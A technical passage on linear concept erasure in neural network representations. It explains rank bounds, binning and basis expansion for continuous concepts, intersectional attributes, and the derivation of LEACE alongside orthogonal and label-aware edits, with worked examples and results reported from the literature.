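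The outcome also depends on the numbering. Swapping the codes of classes 2 and 3 would make the eraser merge classes 1 and 2 and leave class 3 apart. With the original order, deleting one direction merges all three classes only if the mean of class 2 lies on the line through the other two. Coding the classes as 1, 2 and 3 assumes that the representation moves along a straight line from one class to the next. One-hot coding avoids this assumption, but the eraser then deletes one more dimension here.

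### Asking the eraser for more

Researchers can remove more than the covariance with Z by giving the same eraser several functions of Z as separate columns. Each column increases the erasure rank by at most one.

| Columns given to the eraser | What has zero covariance or equal means afterwards | What can remain | Most dimensions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Z and its multiples | Any bend in the mean curve | 1 |
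| Z, Z², …, Z^m | Every polynomial in Z up to degree m | Bends that these polynomials miss | m |
| One-hot labels for K bins | The K bin means | Changes within a bin | K − 1 |
| Sines and cosines at m frequencies | Every pattern made of those m waves | Faster waves | 2m |

In the first example, adding Z² as a column removes the parabola. The covariance of X = (Z, Z² − 1) with Z² is (0, 2), so the eraser now deletes the second coordinate as well as the first. This achieves mean independence, but it leaves X constant and so erases the whole representation. A third coordinate Z³ − 3Z would survive, because it has zero covariance with both Z and Z², and deleting it would require adding the column Z³.

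For a concept with only K values, powers up to K − 1 are always enough, since a polynomial of that degree can pass through any K points. In the three-class example, the squared codes 1, 4 and 9 have covariance (−11/3, −5/3, 0) with X. This vector isn't parallel to (3, 1, 0), so the eraser deletes the first two coordinates, as it would with one-hot labels. With a continuous concept, a finite set of functions is enough if the mean curve is a combination of those functions and a constant. The covariances with those functions then determine the whole curve, so erasing them makes it flat.

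Binning turns the real number into a class, such as an age group, and restores the full guarantee for convex losses. But that guarantee covers only the bin label, and the exact value can still be visible within each bin. Binning also does not ensure zero covariance with Z. Suppose X = (Z, Z³), where Z is standard normal, and the two bins hold the values below and above 0. The bin means are −(0.80, 1.60) and (0.80, 1.60), so mean projection deletes the direction (1, 2) and keeps a multiple of 2Z − Z³. This quantity averages zero in both bins, but its covariance with Z is −1 and its variance is 7, so a linear probe still explains one seventh of the variance of Z. Supplying Z as a further column eliminates this leak, but in this example it also removes the only dimension left.

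Encoding a repeating quantity, such as the hour of the day, as a single number puts the end of one cycle far from the start of the next. Let t run evenly from 0 to 1 over a day, and suppose the representation traces a circle, X = (cos 2πt, sin 2πt). The covariance of t with the cosine is zero and with the sine is −0.16, so an eraser fitted to t deletes only the sine. A linear probe can still distinguish midnight from noon perfectly, because the cosine is 1 at midnight and −1 at noon. If the concept is instead encoded in two columns, cos 2πt and sin 2πt, the eraser deletes both coordinates and maps every time of day to the same point.

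Erasing the sine and cosine of a compass direction θ may leave higher-frequency patterns in place, such as cos 2θ, which is 1 for north and south and −1 for east and west. Erasing each further frequency removes up to two more dimensions. For the seven days of the week, the sines and cosines at three frequencies give six columns that carry the same information as one-hot labels, so erasing them makes all seven means equal.

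Such circles occur in trained models. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory*, averaged the internal vectors of ten speech models over words of the same duration. In two dimensions, the averages make almost one full turn from the start of a word to its end. In HuBERT, one of the ten, the angle tracks the fraction of the word that has elapsed with an R² of 0.983. They also located such a plane using the cross-covariance that LEACE computes, but did not erase it.

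An eraser fitted only to the elapsed share would have the problem of the missing cosine and leave the middle of a word distinguishable from its ends. Sine and cosine columns would work better, but they might not remove all the timing information. The plane accounts for only 54% to 79% of the variation among the averages, depending on the model and layer, and some of the rest could also reflect timing.

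### The span of the conditional means

An older statistical literature on inverse regression studies the curve m(z) directly. Inverse regression estimates how the average of X changes with a response, whereas ordinary regression predicts the response from X. *Bayesian inverse regression for dimension reduction with small datasets* (2019) describes this changing average as a curve centred on the overall mean. *Slicing-free Inverse Regression in High-dimensional Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2023) defines the inverse regression subspace as the span of all differences E[X | Y = y] − E[X], where Y is the response.

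With the concept in the role of Y, an eraser has to delete this subspace to achieve mean independence. After the edit, the gap between the mean at value z and the overall mean is P(m(z) − E[X]). This gap is zero for every z exactly when P sends the whole span to zero. The minimum number of dimensions to delete is therefore the dimension of the span, which can be large even when the concept is a single number. A straight mean curve spans one dimension, a parabola spans two, and a curve that keeps turning in new directions can span all d.

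Sliced inverse regression estimates the subspace by sorting the examples into slices according to Y and averaging X within each slice. It then extracts the leading directions from a weighted covariance matrix of these averages, as *Conditional regression for single-index models* (2020) describes. The slices are the bins of the previous subsection. For one-hot bins, each column of Σ_XZ is a positive multiple of the difference between a slice mean and the overall mean. *Continuous inverse regression* (2014) considers more general functions of Y in place of slices, as basis expansion does for erasure.

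Regression uses these directions to predict the response and usually needs an extra condition on the distribution of X to show that they are the relevant ones. Erasure doesn't need that condition, because its target is the span of the gaps m(z) − E[X]. In the population, every covariance of X with a function of Z is a weighted average of these gaps, so it lies in their span. Adding powers of Z or narrower bins can therefore bring an eraser closer to mean independence while deleting only directions that mean independence requires it to delete.

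With real data, the slices also have to contain enough examples. *Inverse regression for ridge recovery II* (2018) repeats the original advice to give all slices nearly equal numbers of examples, and *Bayesian inverse regression* warns that slicing is often inaccurate on small datasets.

### When the concept is itself a long vector

The number of columns also grows when the concept is a whole vector. Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, ask what a medical model extracts from raw data beyond the features that clinicians use. This requires removing a vector of expert features from a vector computed from the raw data. In their toy example, both vectors have four coordinates, and each coordinate of one correlates with a single coordinate of the other, with correlations of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3.

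The cross-covariance matrix has rank 4, so exact erasure deletes everything. It removes a full dimension for a correlation of 0.3, where one quantity explains only 9% of the other's variance, just as it does for a correlation of 1. Tello Ayala and colleagues instead delete only the directions whose correlation reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7, the two weakly related coordinates remain. A linear probe can still explain 9% of the variance of the corresponding expert features, so this method deliberately gives up linear guardedness. That suits their audit but would be a poor choice for hiding the expert features.

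### A trained alternative for continuous concepts

Kernelized rate-distortion maximization, or KRaM, tries to hide continuous and vector-valued concepts from nonlinear predictors as well. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, train a neural network f that turns each representation into a new one of fixed length. Let F be the matrix whose n rows are the new vectors. The starting point is a formula from information theory for the number of bits needed to store the vectors with an error of at most ε:

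R(F) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/nε²) FFᵀ).

The value is high when the vectors spread out in many directions and low when they crowd together. KRaM also computes a second version, R(F|K), which multiplies each entry of FFᵀ by a measure K_ij of how similar the concept values of examples i and j are. For continuous concepts K_ij comes from a Gaussian function, close to 1 for similar values and close to 0 for distant ones. Only pairs with similar values then have much influence, and the quantity rises as their vectors move apart. Training maximises

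R(F|K) − λ|R(F) − b|,

where b is the value of R for the original representations and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term pushes apart examples with similar concept values. The second keeps the overall spread near its original level, so that the network can't simply expand the whole cloud or collapse it to a point. If training succeeds, the distances between vectors no longer reflect the concept.

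Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested KRaM on a dataset of US communities, erasing the share of African American residents and then predicting the crime rate. They divided the share into bins for the older methods they compared, which require classes. They did not include LEACE. The probe was a small neural network. "Neighbours kept" is the overlap between each example's nearest neighbours before and after the edit, counting the nearest half of the dataset as neighbours.

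| Method | Error for the erased share (higher is better) | Error for the crime rate (lower is better) | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.030 | 0.046 | 1.00 |
| INLP with bins | 0.056 | 0.055 | 0.90 |
| R-LACE with bins | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.81 |
| KRaM, linear map | 0.082 | 0.067 | 0.69 |
| KRaM, neural network | 0.104 | 0.069 | 0.59 |
| Random vectors | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.50 |

KRaM made the erased share hardest to predict, but it also kept the fewest neighbours of any real edit in the table and raised the error in predicting the crime rate by half. The comparison doesn't show how close KRaM came to complete erasure, because the table lacks the natural baseline, the error of a constant guess. A network trained on random vectors is not a reliable substitute, since it can overfit and do worse than a constant guess.

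On synthetic data with one continuous concept, KRaM raised the probe's error from 0.006 to 0.109, while INLP with bins raised it to 0.084. In a third test, the concept was a vector of scores for how strongly an online comment refers to each of several religions. Erasing this concept from GPT-3.5 embeddings with KRaM reduced a classifier's accuracy in recognising toxic comments only from 93.2% to 92.1%. The error in predicting the religion scores was up to 76% higher than with the best competing method.

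KRaM has no closed-form solution and no proof that a given class of predictors will fail. The user must choose the similarity function and λ, train a network and measure how much of the concept remains. Saillenfest and Lemberger (*Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, 2025) object that a nonlinear map may damage unrelated information. They also point out that such methods learn invertible maps, which only come close to losing information as training proceeds. An invertible map keeps the concept in principle, however hard it may be to extract.

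Their own method learns an orthogonal projection to make the entire distribution of the representations, not just the mean, the same in every class. This projection discards dimensions. The method works only for discrete concepts, so anyone applying it to age or length would first have to choose bins.

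## How many dimensions must be deleted

An eraser r(x) = Px + b can bring the cross-covariance to zero only by deleting dimensions of the representation, and the rank of Σ_XZ determines how many.

### The null-space condition

Adding the constant b changes no covariance, and multiplying X by P multiplies its covariance with Z by P:

Cov(PX + b, Z) = PΣ_XZ.

The edited vector therefore has zero covariance with the concept exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0, meaning that P sends every column of Σ_XZ to zero. For one-hot labels, *LEACE* concludes that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the eraser to linearly guard Z. For a real-valued concept, the same condition gives the least-squares guarantee of the previous section.

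The vectors that P sends to zero form its null space. If the null space contains the columns of Σ_XZ, it also contains every linear combination of them. Those combinations make up the column space of Σ_XZ, whose dimension is its rank r. The rank of a d × d matrix and the dimension of its null space add up to d, so P has rank at most d − r. The edited vectors still have d coordinates, but they vary in at most d − r dimensions, so any affine eraser must delete at least r.

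Deleting r dimensions is also enough. If the columns of a matrix U are r perpendicular unit vectors that span the column space, then P = I − UUᵀ sends the column space to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, point out that LEACE and SAL both have this smallest possible null space and differ only in where they map the points. The bound applies only to maps that treat every example alike, since an edit that uses the labels can shift each class separately without deleting any dimensions.

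Shrinking a direction leaves its information recoverable, so P must delete it. If P multiplies a direction by 0.01, the covariance falls to 1% of its original size, but a probe with weights 100 times as large makes the same predictions. Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023) deliberately accept this compromise in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses data by keeping the directions of greatest variance, and their fair version searches only among directions that have zero covariance with a demographic label. To regain some accuracy, they append the ordinary PCA vector multiplied by a small number λ. They acknowledge that any positive λ keeps all the information that ordinary PCA keeps. A penalty on large weights makes that information harder to use, so the protection depends on how the next person trains their model.

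### The rank for classes and for numbers

Σ_XZ has d rows, so r is at most d. With one-hot labels for k classes, its k columns p_j(μ_j − μ) sum to zero, so at most k − 1 of them are linearly independent and r ≤ min(d, k − 1). The columns for m real-valued coordinates need not sum to zero, so the bound for them is min(d, m). Similarly, the fair PCA of Kleindessner and colleagues can keep up to d − k + 1 dimensions when there are k groups.

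The rank r is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the class means, so it falls below k − 1 when the means fit in a space with fewer than k − 1 dimensions. The three means in the earlier example form a triangle, so r is 2. If the means of ten age groups lay on one straight line, every column of Σ_XZ would be a multiple of the line's direction, and deleting that direction would make all ten means equal. Eighteen means in a plane would require deleting two directions. Means computed from a finite sample almost never fit exactly in a smaller space, so noise usually raises the estimated rank to k − 1.

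Just as a weak correlation cost a full dimension in the medical example, so can a tiny difference between class means.

When k − 1 reaches d, exact erasure may leave nothing. Suppose that representations have three coordinates and four equally common classes have the means

(1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1).

These are four corners of a cube, no two adjacent. They average to the origin and any three are linearly independent, so r is 3. P = 0 is the only matrix that sends all four to zero, so the eraser replaces every representation with the same vector b.

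BERT's representations have 768 dimensions, so erasing 45 fine-grained parts of speech requires deleting at most 44 of them, or less than 6%. Erasing a concept with 400 classes could require deleting more than half. With 769 classes or more, exact erasure may require mapping every representation to the same output, which is an obstacle to hiding which word of a large vocabulary a vector represents. Even with far fewer classes, deleting each dimension may also remove other useful information.

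### Several attributes at once

One can hide a document's language and source together by concatenating their one-hot codes and treating the result as a single concept. Kleindessner and colleagues do this for attributes such as gender and race. If the attributes have a and b classes, Σ_XZ has a + b columns. The first a columns sum to zero, as do the last b, so the rank is at most (a − 1) + (b − 1) = a + b − 2.

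Fitting two erasers separately and applying them in turn can leave an attribute detectable. Suppose the representation's covariance is (1, 0, 0) with one attribute and (1, 1, 0) with the other. Deleting the direction (1, 0, 0) changes the second covariance to (0, 1, 0). An orthogonal projection that was fitted to the original (1, 1, 0) then changes it to (−0.5, 0.5, 0), so a probe can still detect the second attribute. Fitting one eraser to both attributes jointly, or refitting the second eraser to the output of the first, avoids this.

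Even a correct joint fit of this kind guards each attribute only separately, so it can miss information about how the attributes combine, as the four class means above show. Let two attributes A and B each take the values +1 and −1, with all four combinations equally common, and let the representation be (A, B, AB). The third coordinate is the exclusive-or of A and B, which indicates whether they agree.

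| A | B | Representation | After guarding A and B separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| +1 | −1 | (1, −1, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

The covariance with A is (1, 0, 0) and with B it is (0, 1, 0), so the eraser deletes the first two coordinates. The average is then (0, 0, 0) for either value of A and for either value of B, and no linear probe can predict either attribute better than a constant guess. But a linear probe for "A equals B" is still always right. To hide the combination as well, the eraser must treat the four combinations of A and B as four classes, which here means deleting the last coordinate too.

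If attributes A and B have a and b classes, there are ab combinations, and guarding all of them requires deleting up to ab − 1 dimensions, which is (a − 1)(b − 1) more than the maximum for guarding the attributes separately. For three languages and four sources, the maximum is 5 dimensions separately and 11 jointly. For attributes with 20 and 30 classes, it is 48 separately and 599 jointly. Combinations that never occur don't count toward the joint maximum. Guarding the combinations also guards each attribute, because the mean for any class of A or B is a weighted average of the means for the combinations that include it.

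The exclusive-or has a practical counterpart in fairness work. A classifier can treat women and men alike on average, and white people and people of colour alike on average, while treating women of colour worse than everyone else. Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021) call this gerrymandering in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*. They tested it on tweets labelled with the writer's gender, age, location and race, each of which took two values. Specifying one or more of these attributes gives 3⁴ − 1 = 80 overlapping groups, such as "women" or "white women outside the US". They ran INLP with one classifier per group, which by their count removed 80 dimensions in every round. After four rounds, the model's ability to detect hate speech dropped sharply.

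Each of the 80 groups is a union of some of the 16 complete combinations, so equalising the means of those 16 also equalises the means of all 80. By the rank bound, this requires deleting at most 15 dimensions, compared with the 320 deleted after four rounds.

To slow the loss, Subramanian and colleagues deleted only the main direction of the stacked classifier weights in each round. They then measured how far each group's true positive rate was from the overall rate. On the tweets, the average gap was 0.102 without erasure. With a loss of up to 10% of predictive performance allowed, the gap fell to 0.076 when they erased the attributes separately and 0.054 when they used all 80 groups. Covering combinations made little difference to the average on biographies of nurses and surgeons, with gender and national wealth as attributes, where the gap was 0.087 with separate erasure and 0.088 with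 the combined groups. INLP doesn't enforce equal means, so the experiment can't show what exact joint erasure would achieve.

### Why iterative removal deletes more

Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE and INLP by erasing part of speech from BERT, one layer at a time. They used English sentences labelled with 18 coarse tags, such as noun and verb. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, the most that erasing 18 classes can require. INLP deleted 18 in each of 20 rounds, or 360 in all, nearly half of the representation. After INLP, a probe could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

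*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* reports similar numbers for three grammatical properties, with the target word either visible to BERT or masked.

| Property | Classes | Upper bound on r | INLP directions, word visible | INLP directions, word masked | Fall in measured rank, word masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 41 | 40 | 779 | 738 | 425 |
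| Fine part of speech | 45 | 44 | 765 | 900 | 440 |
| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 11 | 240 | 240 | 210 |

Some of these counts exceed BERT's 768 coordinates, so many of the directions must overlap. For mean projection and LEACE, the paper lists 41, 45 and 12 directions, one per class, but one fewer would be enough in each case. The paper's mean projection uses the difference between each class mean and the mean of all other examples. These differences equal (μ_j − μ)/(1 − p_j), so they are linearly dependent for the same reason as the columns of Σ_XZ.

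INLP's extra deletions lowered probe accuracy in two of the three cases. With the word visible, a new probe identified the grammatical relation 9.7% of the time after INLP and 14.3% after LEACE, compared with 11.4% for always guessing the most common relation. For coarse parts of speech, the probe was right 33.9% of the time after INLP and 25.9% after LEACE, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common one. Neither result contradicts the theorem, because it is about convex losses, not accuracy, and assumes exact population means.

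INLP deletes more dimensions than necessary because the directions a classifier uses usually differ from those in which X covaries with the concept. A least-squares probe has the weights Σ_XX⁻¹Σ_XZ, where Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of X. In the three-class example, the probe also puts weight on coordinate 3 to cancel noise, so its weight vectors span the directions (2, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0). The first round of INLP deletes these two directions. The class means along the remaining direction, (1, 0, 2)/√5, are 0.89, −0.45 and −0.45. Class 1 still has a different mean from the other two, so INLP needs another round, which deletes the last dimension. Deleting only coordinates 1 and 2 would have erased the concept and kept coordinate 3.

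The first round thus removed part of a coordinate that did not differ between classes and kept part of one that did. If the coordinates had equal variance and were uncorrelated, the weights would be proportional to the columns of Σ_XZ and one round would have been enough.

A support vector machine has the same problem for a different reason. Haghighatkhah and colleagues note that its direction depends mainly on the points of each class near the boundary, and hardly at all on the many points inside. Moving the inner points shifts the class means without changing the deleted direction.

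When little of the real difference is left, new classifiers fit sampling noise in the training data, and INLP deletes their directions too. The number of rounds also depends on the random starting weights, and the 2025 replication needed more rounds than the original study. LEACE computes its directions from means and covariances, so the same data always give the same edit.

By the null-space theorem, the linear information about three classes occupies at most two dimensions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues accordingly use two differences of means for male-associated, female-associated and neutral words. Ravfogel and colleagues had earlier run INLP for 35 rounds on these three classes and concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions in word vectors. Their count is higher because it reflects how INLP searches for directions rather than the linear structure of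 the concept.

### Stopping at the largest directions

When r is large, it is tempting to delete only the directions that matter most. SAL allows this through the singular value decomposition

Σ_XZ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_r u_r v_rᵀ,

where the u_i are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of X, the v_i are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of Z, and σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are positive. Each singular value σ_i is the covariance between u_i·X and v_i·Z. Shao and colleagues delete u₁ to u_q, where q is the smallest number for which σ₁/σ_{q+1} exceeds a chosen threshold. The remaining covariance between any unit-length combination of the edited vector and any unit-length combination of Z is then at most σ_{q+1}.

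That bounds the covariance but does not guarantee linear guardedness. If q is less than r, some column of the edited cross-covariance matrix is nonzero. For one-hot labels, a linear probe can then beat the best constant predictor, by the derivative argument for cross-entropy. In the three-class example, the singular values are 0.82 and 0.47, with a ratio of 1.73. A threshold of 1.5 deletes only coordinate 1 and leaves classes 2 and 3 apart. A threshold of 2 deletes both coordinates and restores linear guardedness.

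Easily recognised classes can also produce small singular values when they are rare, because each column of Σ_XZ contains the factor p_j. Suppose two classes each make up 49.5% of the examples and have means (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), while a third makes up the other 1% and has mean (0, 10). Every coordinate has variance 1 within each class. The singular values are 0.35 and 0.12. Deleting only the direction with the larger value gives the two common classes the same mean, though they already overlapped heavily. The rare class stays ten standard deviations away from both, and a linear probe can identify it almost without error. Singular values also depend on units. Recording a coordinate on a smaller scale reduces its covariance with Z, but a probe with no penalty on large weights can use it just as well. A threshold on correlations, like the one Tello Ayala and colleagues use, avoids this dependence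 on units.

The result can depend sharply on q. When Shao and colleagues erased gender from the GloVe vectors of 15,000 words, a linear classifier was still perfectly accurate after they deleted one direction, but its accuracy fell to 50.2% after they deleted two. One direction should be enough for two classes. They probably needed a second because their formula assumes the data are already centred, so it averages the products of X and Z without subtracting the means. With uncentred vectors and one-hot labels, the columns become p_jμ_j, which no longer sum to zero. The largest direction can then be close to the average of all the vectors, while the second direction captures the difference between the genders.

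Methods that work without labels can delete too few dimensions without anyone noticing. Kiepura and colleagues sort documents into K clusters and use these as substitute labels, so LEACE deletes at most K − 1 dimensions. If erasing the true languages or sources requires deleting more, the erasure must fail, however sensible the clusters are. They find that weak erasure can result from this shortfall or from poor agreement between the clusters and the true groups. On a collection of Swiss legal texts in three languages, erasure with clusters worked as well as erasure with the true labels. On US Supreme Court documents from three sources, a linear probe scored 0.699 after erasure with clusters and 0.615 after erasure with the true labels, where 0.5 is chance.

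## Choosing the edit: orthogonal, oblique and label-aware erasers

The condition PΣ_XZ = 0 determines which dimensions an eraser must delete, but not which values replace them. *LEACE* illustrates the choice with a representation of two numbers, X₁ and X₂. X₁ and Z are independent, each is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and X₂ = X₁ + Z. Only X₂ covaries with Z. One eraser replaces X₂ with its mean, 0, which moves the vector by a mean squared distance of 2. Another replaces X₂ with X₁, which is also uncorrelated with Z but closer to X₂, so the mean squared distance is only 1.

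The first edit is an orthogonal projection that produces (X₁, 0), and the second is an oblique projection that produces (X₁, X₁). Both edited vectors vary along a single line and contain the same information.

### Orthogonal projection: full-rank SAL

The version of SAL that *LEACE* calls full-rank deletes all r singular directions of Σ_XZ. Let the r columns of U be the singular vectors in the space of X, and let μ be the overall mean. The eraser is then

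r(x) = x − UUᵀ(x − μ).

This eraser sets the deleted coordinates to their averages, so the mean squared edit is the total variance of X along the deleted directions. The original formula has no μ, so on uncentred data it sets the deleted coordinates to 0 instead. This adds |UUᵀμ|² to the mean squared edit without erasing any more information.

Shao and colleagues chose an orthogonal projection because it moves each point to the nearest point of the remaining subspace. They hoped that a classifier trained on the original vectors could still work on the edited ones, although they found that it may need retraining. But the projection gives the nearest point only within a given subspace, and linear guardedness doesn't determine which subspace to use. In the two-number example, the orthogonal eraser projects onto the horizontal axis and moves the point (1, 2) to (1, 0), a distance of 2. The oblique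 eraser moves the same point onto the diagonal at (1, 1), a distance of 1. The nearest point on the diagonal is (1.5, 1.5), but an eraser can't use it because finding it requires X₂, which would leave information about Z in the result.

### Deriving LEACE

LEACE is the affine map that brings the cross-covariance to zero with the smallest mean squared edit. Its four-step derivation works for Σ_XZ of any rank.

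**Centre.** Write X̃ = X − μ, and let c = Pμ + b − μ be the amount by which the edit shifts the overall mean. Then

E|PX + b − X|² = E|PX̃ − X̃|² + |c|²,

because the cross term contains the average of X̃, which is zero. The best constant is therefore b = μ − Pμ, which makes c zero and preserves the mean. Only P remains to be chosen.

**Whiten.** Let W be the inverse of the square root of Σ_XX, so that the coordinates of Y = WX̃ are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. If X doesn't vary in some directions, Σ_XX has no inverse, and W is instead the pseudoinverse of the square root (written with a superscript ⁺), which inverts it in the directions where X varies and maps the others to zero. The cross-covariance of Y with the concept is WΣ_XZ, which still has rank r.

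**Project.** Rotate the axes of Y so that the first r of them span the column space of WΣ_XZ. Only Y₁ to Y_r now covary with Z. Each coordinate of the original representation is a weighted sum of the whitened ones, X̃_i = Σ_j a_ij Y_j, and its edited version is another such sum, Σ_j c_ij Y_j. Because the Y_j are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the mean squared edit of coordinate i is

Σ_j (a_ij − c_ij)².

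Zero covariance with Z forces c_ij = 0 for the first r terms, because their covariances with Z are linearly independent and nonzero weights can't cancel. We can set c_ij = a_ij for the other terms, so they contribute nothing to the edit. The best edit therefore drops only the first r terms. In matrix form, it is an orthogonal projection in the whitened space that removes the column space of WΣ_XZ.

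**Unwhiten.** Multiplying by W⁺ returns the result to the original coordinates. With Π = (WΣ_XZ)(WΣ_XZ)⁺, the matrix that projects onto the column space of WΣ_XZ, the whole eraser is

r(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − μ).

The projection is orthogonal in the whitened space but usually becomes oblique after unwhitening. It still leaves an already edited vector unchanged.

The derivation treated each coordinate separately, so giving some coordinates more weight would not change the answer. The derivation also works for any choice of axes. LEACE therefore minimises the mean squared edit under every weighting of directions at once, including the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction in standard deviations.

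If Σ_XX is invertible, the square roots cancel and the matrix becomes

P = I − Σ_XZ(Σ_XZᵀΣ_XX⁻¹Σ_XZ)⁺Σ_XZᵀΣ_XX⁻¹.

The last factors, Σ_XZᵀΣ_XX⁻¹, are the weights of a least-squares probe for Z. LEACE uses the probe's prediction for an example to calculate how far to move the vector, but it moves the vector along the columns of Σ_XZ. INLP instead deletes the directions of the weights.

The whitening matrix can be triangular instead of a symmetric square root. The method of Tello Ayala and colleagues uses a triangular matrix, but otherwise whitens, projects and unwhitens in the same way. In addition to its correlation threshold, it adds a small constant to the variances to keep the whitening stable.

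### Filling the gap with the best prediction

The formula has a second interpretation, which *LEACE* uses to give an independent proof. A linear feature u·X is uncorrelated with Z exactly when u is perpendicular to every column of Σ_XZ. Each edited coordinate must be one of these features, plus a constant. The one closest to X_i in mean squared distance is, by definition, the least-squares prediction of X_i from all the features uncorrelated with Z. LEACE therefore replaces each coordinate with its best linear prediction from the part of the representation that doesn't covary with the concept.

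Full-rank SAL keeps the same features but doesn't use them to predict the deleted coordinates. LEACE's advantage is exactly the variance this prediction explains. If the retained features are uncorrelated with the deleted ones, the best prediction is the mean and the two erasers coincide. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove a special case in *MidSteer*: if the data have mean zero and identity covariance, subtracting a vector's component along the difference between two class means is equivalent to LEACE. Practitioners often use this subtraction to suppress a concept in a language or image model without first whitening the data.

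An affine map converts either of the two edited vectors into the other. A linear model refitted after the edit, with no penalty on its weights, will therefore make the same predictions from either. The choice matters when later parts of the model stay fixed, because they were trained on vectors like the originals, and when a method relies on distances between vectors.

An orthogonal projection is sometimes preferable even though it makes a larger edit. The projection that Saillenfest and Lemberger learn may not remove even linear information about the concept, so they first apply an orthogonalised version of LEACE, which keeps the combined map an orthogonal projection.

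### The three-class example

In the earlier three-class example, the covariance matrix of X is

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0 | 5/3 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

and the columns of Σ_XZ span the first two coordinate axes. Whitening tilts the first of these axes to (0.98, 0, −0.18) and leaves the direction of the second unchanged. The only direction perpendicular to both is (0.18, 0, 0.98), so it alone survives the projection. Unwhitening turns it into (0.5, 0, 1). Every edited vector is a multiple of this one:

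r(x) = (0.5x₃, 0, x₃).

The prediction view gives the same answer without square roots. Coordinate 3 is the only linear feature uncorrelated with the label. The best prediction of x₁ from x₃ has slope 0.5/1, the covariance of x₁ and x₃ divided by the variance of x₃. Coordinate 2 is uncorrelated with x₃, so its best prediction is its mean, 0.

The orthogonal projection sets both deleted coordinates to 0, for a mean squared change of 3 + 5/3, or about 4.67. LEACE reduces the contribution of x₁ from 3 to 2.75, the variance that x₃ does not explain, for a total of about 4.42. The reduction is small because x₃ explains only a twelfth of the variance of x₁. A language model has hundreds of retained dimensions, which together may predict the deleted ones much better.

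### Edits that use the label

x₁ has one part that comes from the class and another that varies within the class. An eraser that doesn't use labels cannot tell them apart, so it has to remove both. An edit that uses each example's label can remove the first part and keep the second. EleutherAI, a research group that took part in developing LEACE, calls this label-aware edit "Oracle LEACE".

The derivation treats each coordinate X_i as a quantity to predict from Z, the reverse of what a probe does. Least squares splits X_i into a prediction that is linear in Z and a residual that is uncorrelated with Z. Any other edited value that is uncorrelated with Z differs from the residual by something also uncorrelated with Z, which only adds to the squared distance from X_i. The best edit therefore keeps the residual and restores the mean:

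X′ = X − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺(Z − E[Z]),

where Σ_ZZ is the covariance matrix of the concept's own coordinates. For a single real number, the formula subtracts the fitted straight line, whose slope is σ/Var(Z).

With one-hot labels, the least-squares prediction of X from the label is the class mean. The edit becomes

X′ = X − μ_j + μ for an example in class j,

a translation that brings each class to the common mean without changing its shape. If two classes are equally common, each moves half of the way towards the other. In the three-class example, the mean squared edit is the average squared length of the class means, (4 + 2 + 2)/3, or about 2.67. The last two columns below show the effect on one example from class 1.

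| Edit | Edited vector | Mean squared edit | (3, 1, 2) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | (0, 0, x₃) | 4.67 | (0, 0, 2) |
| LEACE | (0.5x₃, 0, x₃) | 4.42 | (1, 0, 2) |
| Label-aware | x − μ_j | 2.67 | (1, 1, 2) |

All three edits make the class means equal, but the label-aware edit preserves the variation within each class in all three dimensions. The difference is greatest when Σ_XZ has rank d, as in Tello Ayala and colleagues' medical example, where LEACE returns a constant but the regression residual still varies. For the coordinate with a correlation of 0.7, the residual retains 51% of the original variance. They consider this a drawback for their audit because a feature they want to remove survives in a noisy form.

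Using the label can also add information about the label to the edited vector. Suppose that X is a single number, either 0 or 1, and that two classes are equally common. In class A both values are equally likely, and in class B the value is 1 three times out of four. The best guess of the class from X is right 62.5% of the time. The class means are 0.5 and 0.75, so the label-aware edit adds 0.125 to every member of class A and subtracts 0.125 from every member of class B. The edited values are 0.125 and 1.125 in class A, and −0.125 and 0.875 in class B. The means are now equal, but the classes no longer share any values, so anyone who knows which values belong to which class can identify the class every time.

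EleutherAI found the same effect in preliminary experiments, where neural networks trained from scratch on data with the label-aware edit often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. An eraser avoids this risk because its output is a function of X alone, so it can't contain more information about Z than X does. EleutherAI therefore recommends the label-aware edit mainly for studying trained models with fixed weights, which can't learn to use the traces the edit leaves.

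A similar translation appears in research on steering, which changes a model's internal representations to influence its output. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) look for the smallest affine edit that makes the means of two classes equal while changing only one class. The solution adds μ₁ − μ₀ to every member of class 0. With balanced classes, its mean squared edit is twice that of the label-aware version, because one class moves the full distance between the means instead of both moving half. Steering also has a different goal, which is to move every example to the side of a chosen class, such as non-toxic text.

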